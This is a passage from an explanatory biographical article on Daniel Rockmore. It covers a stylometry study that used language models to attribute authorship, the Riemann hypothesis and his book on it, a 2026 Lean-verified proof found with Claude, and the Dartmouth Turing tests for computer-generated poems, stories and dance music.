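The formula is closely related to the measure used in the Supreme Court study. In theory, a model's loss on someone else's text equals the unpredictability of that text plus a KL divergence. If each model captured its author perfectly, the unpredictability would cancel and d would be the average of the two KL divergences, which is the quantity that Carlson and his co-authors used. But d would compare whole sequences of words, while they compared the frequencies of 307 words.

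### The fifteenth Oz book

Among the real authors, Thompson was close to Baum and far from Austen. Baum created the Oz series and Thompson continued it. The fifteenth book, *The Royal Book of Oz* (1921), first appeared under Baum's name, but scholars now generally credit Thompson.

Stropkay and colleagues trained a model on each author's undisputed Oz books and tested both on the disputed one. The model trained on Thompson's books had the lower loss. They also tested the models on one non-Oz book by each author, and each time the model trained on that author did better, so the models had learned more than the characters and places of Oz.

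A statistical analysis from 2003 had already pointed to Thompson, so the new result is better evidence for the method than for the authorship. The test also had only two candidates, so one of the two models would have had the lower loss even if a third person had written the book.

### Which words carry the style

To find out what the models relied on, the researchers trained new ones on altered texts. One version replaced every function word with a placeholder, and another did the same with every content word. The last version replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb.

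| Training text | Authors whose patterns the models learned | Authors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete text | 8 of 8 | None |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 | Thompson, Melville |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 | Austen, Dickens, Melville |
| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 | Baum, Thompson, Fitzgerald, Melville, Twain |

A difference counts here only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. At the more common threshold of one in twenty, the last three rows would be 7, 6 and 4. The researchers found no reliable overall difference between content words and function words, but results varied a great deal between individual authors. Austen's model showed the strongest preference of the eight with only content words, and none with only function words.

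That is awkward for a tradition built on function words, but content words include names and subjects as well as style, and anyone who has read several Oz books will expect the next to mention Dorothy. The test of grammar may also have been unfair. There are only a few dozen part-of-speech tags, so guessing among them at random already gives a loss below 4. If training stopped at 3.0 here too, the part-of-speech models may have learned little more than which tags are common.

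All eight authors wrote in English, in overlapping periods, and the models had whole books to learn from. An anonymous email contains far less text. A case with a thousand suspects would also need a thousand models, while counting function words takes very little computation. Cafiero, Ing and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Am Too Old For This Style!*, a study of French novelists, that authors change with age and that most computational methods ignore this. Stropkay and colleagues note that deliberate imitation might fool their models. The Bruegel study included real imitators, but the nearest equivalent among the eight novelists is Thompson, who took over another writer's series without necessarily trying to copy his prose.

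## Writing for the public on mathematics, models and AI

In 2005 Rockmore published *Stalking the Riemann Hypothesis*, a book for general readers on what was then the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

### What the hypothesis says

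Primes become rarer as numbers grow. The first hundred whole numbers include 25 primes, and the hundred just after a million include only six. Carl Friedrich Gauss found that near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, ln x is 13.8, so about seven in every hundred numbers should be prime. Adding up these proportions to a million gives about 78,630 primes, and the true count is 78,498.

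The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can become, but it does so indirectly, through the zeros of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same value:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

For s = 2 the first four factors are 4/3, 9/8, 25/24 and 49/48, and their product is already about 1.595. The two formulas agree because each whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way.

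Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and he extended the function to values of s where the sum has no finite value. A zero is an input for which the output is 0. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and are easy to find. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann thought it very likely that this real part is always ½, which would put these zeros on a single vertical line on a graph.

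Each of these zeros contributes a wave to the difference between Gauss's estimate and the true count, much as waves make up a signal in Fourier analysis. The zero's imaginary part sets the wave's frequency, and its real part sets how fast the wave grows. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner equally far to the right, whose wave would grow faster. So the errors are smallest if every zero is on the line, which is why Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over the count. In that case the error up to x is at most about √x times a logarithm. For x equal to a million, a bound that Lowell Schoenfeld derived from the hypothesis in 1976 is about 550, and the actual error is about 130.

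### How the book tells the story

The prologue, which AbeBooks reproduces, opens in New York in 2002, as mathematicians gather at the Courant Institute to discuss the problem and perhaps hear of its solution. Rockmore plays on the word "zero," moving from the zeros in the numbers of the city's restaurants and dollars to those of the zeta function. He describes the function without writing out its formula, comparing it to a Rube Goldberg machine that turns one number into another through many complicated steps.

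Reviewers disagreed about whether this worked. New Scientist's review, *Stalking the Riemann Hypothesis* (2005), called the book fully accessible to non-specialists. Publishers Weekly's review, also titled *Stalking the Riemann Hypothesis*, praised the elegant writing but objected that, without the zeta function, Rockmore "can really talk only around the subject." In Plus' *Two books on the Riemann hypothesis* (2008), the mathematician Karla Diaz Ordaz liked the anecdotes and wide coverage, but she too regretted the formula's absence and thought the story sometimes read like a collection of unconnected facts.

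The complaint seems fair. Euler's product fits on one line, and without it a reader has to take on trust that a function built from all the whole numbers is related to the primes.

The book's last four chapters cover newer research, which connects the zeros with random matrices. Physicists use such matrices, grids filled with random numbers, to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. In the early 1970s Hugh Montgomery, a number theorist, was studying the distances between zeros. He conjectured that, if u is the distance between two zeros in units of the average gap, such pairs occur with relative frequency

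1 − (sin πu / πu)².

Zeros scattered at random would give a value of 1 at every distance. Montgomery's formula gives only 0.19 at a quarter of the average gap, so zeros seldom lie close together. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognized the formula from his own field, where it describes the eigenvalues of random matrices.

In Rockmore's version of the meeting, Dyson stops Montgomery and writes the formula down himself. Graham (2006), in *Stalking the Riemann Hypothesis*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America, found this hard to believe. In John Derbyshire's rival book, *Prime Obsession*, Montgomery states the formula first, an account based on a lecture by Montgomery. Derbyshire dates the meeting to 1972, which fits the published article, while Rockmore dates it to 1974. Graham recommended Derbyshire's book first and Rockmore's second, particularly for its last four chapters.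 One of them, "God May Not Play Dice, but What About Cards?", relates random matrices to reorderings, the subject of Rockmore's early research.

Rockmore also explained mathematics through everyday objects in person. For the Washington Post profile *Count Him In*, Weeks (2005) followed him around Manhattan as he found mathematics in a sunflower's spirals and a grocer's stack of tomatoes. At lunch he used a piece of cake to show that if one person cuts and the other chooses, the cutter is sure of half, while the chooser can take the piece that looks slightly bigger. If each person judges their own piece, the two shares can add up to more than the whole.

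Rockmore had no plans to solve the Riemann hypothesis himself. "I just have to say this problem is truly out of my league," he told O'Brien (2005) for the Boston Globe profile *The professor's days are numbered*. He also told Weeks that "some poor schmo" might disprove the hypothesis and not get the million-dollar prize.

### The proof of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files for the proof checker Lean, rather than as a paper (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

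The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two programs confirmed that its final theorem matched the Mathlib statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have been proved unable to accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

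The proof is hard to understand. Alpöge had the AI write a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop,'" according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). He plans to write a proper account once he can simplify the argument.

Others have already shortened the code. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide written like a conventional paper. The November 22 draft still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

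Twenty-five years earlier, Rockmore had written about what makes a proof convincing in a review of David Auburn's play *Proof* for The Chronicle of Higher Education. In *Uncertainty Is Certain in Mathematics and Life*, Rockmore (2000) argued that anyone with the right background could in theory check all of a proof's steps, and that "any two persons would make the same judgment." Computers had by then confirmed the Riemann hypothesis in more than a billion cases, but no number of separate cases can prove a claim about infinitely many. Rockmore noted that mathematicians still classed the question as undecided, even though they had more evidence for it than our species has had for the rising of the sun.

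Alpöge's proof does very well by this standard, since its many checkers all gave the same result. But a person reading one line every ten seconds would need more than twenty years of full-time work to read the original version. The essay also compares a beautiful proof to a great romance novel, with twists, surprise appearances and a narrative that draws the reader toward a satisfying end. The 2026 proof doesn't yet give mathematicians that experience. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person," and that only the Lean code was a reason to take it seriously.

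In Auburn's play, a former student finds a proof about primes among a dead mathematician's notebooks, and the characters have to work out whether it is correct and who wrote it. The Lean community settled whether the Riemann proof was correct within a day, but mathematicians still disagree about who wrote it. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, states that credit and responsibility for a proof belong to people, whatever systems they used.

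### His father's theorem

In June 2021, The New Yorker published Rockmore's essay "My Father's Theorem." According to the Santa Fe Institute, it follows the chains of people and reasoning that lead to theorems such as Fermat's last theorem. Pierre de Fermat wrote that theorem in a margin around 1637, and Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed its proof in the 1990s.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *My Father's Theorem* takes its title from a 1959 result by Rockmore's father, a physicist at Rutgers University. The theorem states, roughly, that a very large system of particles of a certain kind, if it is not superfluid, resists being spun exactly as much as a rigid body would. According to an excerpt in the piece, the name "the Rockmore theorem" appeared in print in 1977, perhaps for the only time, in an article by a Soviet physicist. His father hung a photocopy of the page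 on his office door, with the last three words underlined in black pen. Colleagues on his hallway had posters for conferences where they were the main speakers.

The excerpt is about recognition, and the photocopy shows how much a single mention by a stranger can mean to a scientist. An AI system's proofs still depend on earlier people's work. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof includes a census of the published results that the proof uses.

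In a December 2020 New Yorker essay, Rockmore remembered three mathematicians who had died that year: John Conway, Ronald Graham and Freeman Dyson. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he called Dyson the most deserving physicist never to receive a Nobel Prize.

### Where models fail

A mathematical model can't have the certainty of a proof, because it describes something outside mathematics. Rockmore's review of *Proof* starts from an old calculus problem that begins "Consider a spherical cow." He wrote that a mathematician can derive permanent truths about a spherical cow, but those truths may or may not apply to a real one.

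He returned to the subject in January 2024 in "How Much of the World Is It Possible to Model?", also in The New Yorker. A successful model "needs to replicate the known while generalizing into the unknown," he wrote in a passage that Dartmouth reproduces. His example is the solar system. For centuries astronomers put the Earth at the center and described the planets' motions using circles, which only partly worked. More data and freer thinking led to models with elliptical orbits around the sun, which helped scientists find the law of gravity.

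The two requirements can conflict, since anyone can match known data by adding enough adjustments. Only a test on new data can show whether the adjustments meant anything. Rockmore's later study of authors' styles included such a test, using books left out of the language models' training.

Rockmore treats models as ordinary tools. Surgeons routinely plan brain operations with descendants of a model by two Dartmouth professors, David Roberts and Keith Paulsen, according to a notice from Dartmouth's medical school. People seldom question routine tools, so this familiarity is a reason for care. Rockmore says readers should keep asking why the mathematics is so effective and "recognizing where it isn't," according to Dartmouth's *On the limits of mathematical models*.

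### Turing tests for poems, stories and dance music

In 2015 Rockmore and Michael Casey, a Dartmouth professor of music and computer science, invited programmers to make computers produce art that people could not tell from human work. The contest, Rockmore's longest public involvement with AI, adapted the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a questioner could tell a computer from a person in conversation. Rockmore told the Santa Fe Institute that people always say a computer can't write a novel or a poem, and that he hoped researchers would take that as a challenge and develop "creative intelligence."

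In *Could artificial intelligence create culture?*, Rockmore (2016) set out the rules for testing literary and music programs. A literary program received a noun or short phrase, such as "dog" or "cheese grater," and had to turn it into a sonnet or a short story. Ideally, it could produce endless different works from the same prompt. A music program received one track and built a dance set around it from a fixed library of recordings. To pass, a literary program had to convince most of the judges that a person had written its work, while a dance set needed at least half the audience's votes.

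The first results came in May 2016, and Dartmouth (2016) published the details.

| Contest | Completed entries | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnets | 2 programs, 2 sonnets each | 6 sonnets by people | All three judges identified every machine sonnet |
| Short stories | 3 programs, 1 story each | 8 stories by people | One story fooled one judge |
| Dance music | 8 programs, 3 of them finalists | 3 human DJs | Best two sets won 39% and 38% of the votes as "human" |

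Three months earlier, Rockmore had told Stearns (2016), in *Daniel Rockmore on the Beauty and Topicality of Math*, that he wouldn't be surprised if a sonnet passed, but that stories would be harder because "narrative is the tricky part." The sonnets fooled none of the judges. A judge guessing at random would label all ten sonnets correctly about once in a thousand tries, so the judges had clearly noticed some difference between the human and machine sonnets, though they had seen the work of only two programs.

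The winning sonnet program, from the University of Southern California, used the word "floor" to generate a poem that begins "The dirty rusty wooden dresser drawer." The rhymes mostly work, but the lines don't connect. Robert Siegel, a radio journalist and one of the judges, said the machine poems "didn't seem to be about anything," as Rockmore recalled to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper. Rockmore thought they would have sounded wonderful to someone who wasn't trying to make sense of them. He also pointed out that the judges were trying to identify machine-written poems, whereas people don't read greeting card verse with that aim.

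Rockmore suggested that the dance programs did so much better because listeners had grown used to computers in pop music, and that a century of computer-generated novels might have made the machine stories seem less strange. A simpler explanation is that the dance programs chose and mixed recordings that people had made, while the sonnet programs had to produce every line. The published results also don't include the votes for the human DJs. If many dancers took the human DJs for machines as well, 39 percent may have been close to a human score.

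Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, objected to the whole idea. Poetry "needs to come from the experience of human meaning," she wrote to the Associated Press for *Dartmouth contest shows computers aren't such good poets* (2016). Rockmore replied that a program that could instantly write beautiful stories would be wonderful and would not stop people from writing great things. "They are both different art forms," he said. He and Casey thought the programmer would be the artist in such cases.

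But in his essay, written before the results, Rockmore left that question open. He described the sonnet form as a kind of algorithm that people carry out, and asked whether a text still belongs entirely to its writer after a word processor has corrected the grammar. If it doesn't, many human entries would also be partly the work of machines, and a test that classifies each entry as either human or machine work would be somewhat less meaningful.

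### From imitation to collaboration

The contest changed in the same direction in 2017, when it added categories in which machines played music or danced with people. A musical accompanist by Christopher Raphael of Indiana University was the only entry to convince most of the judges, according to the Neukom Institute's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in Creative Arts* (2017). The organizers had made the story contest easier by asking programs only to finish a story that a person had begun, but nobody entered. Rockmore said the results moved the discussion away from humans versus machines and toward ways of working together.

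For 2018 the organizers added limericks and children's stories. They also asked judges in some categories to assess quality, because artists who worked with computers had told Rockmore that being interesting mattered more than passing for human. In Dartmouth's *New Turing Tests* (2017), he imagined a poet using a machine's sonnet as a first draft, keeping its few "gems of expression" and replacing the rest, which the contest's rules still forbade. He also explained that a program could write a second sentence on the same subject as the first, but had trouble making one event cause another, and continuing to do so as the story grew. He said the contests really showed "just how interesting human beings are."

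That conclusion was reasonable for the programs of 2016 and 2017, but it would not hold for those of 2026, which write coherent stories on request. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months Dartmouth reported that it had composed "reams of poetry." After the first contest, Digital Trends' *One of these poems was written by an AI* had asked Rockmore whether AI would ever meet human standards in literature. He answered that it would not for a while, though perhaps sooner for a particular form such as the sonnet. He added that the standard itself changes as writers rely more on machines. He had been blunter with Stearns, telling her, "Well, it will happen," when she asked how close computers were to being indistinguishable from humans.

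In August 2025 Rockmore published a New Yorker essay on brainstorming with a chatbot, which this account does not draw on.

Stearns also asked whether Rockmore was optimistic or pessimistic about technology. "I think it's a question of vigilance," he said. "Nothing is for free." Ethicists had taken an interest in genes as soon as people understood what a gene could do, he said, but he wondered where they had been when someone created the first computer game. He considered John Kemeny, the co-inventor of BASIC, an early exception.
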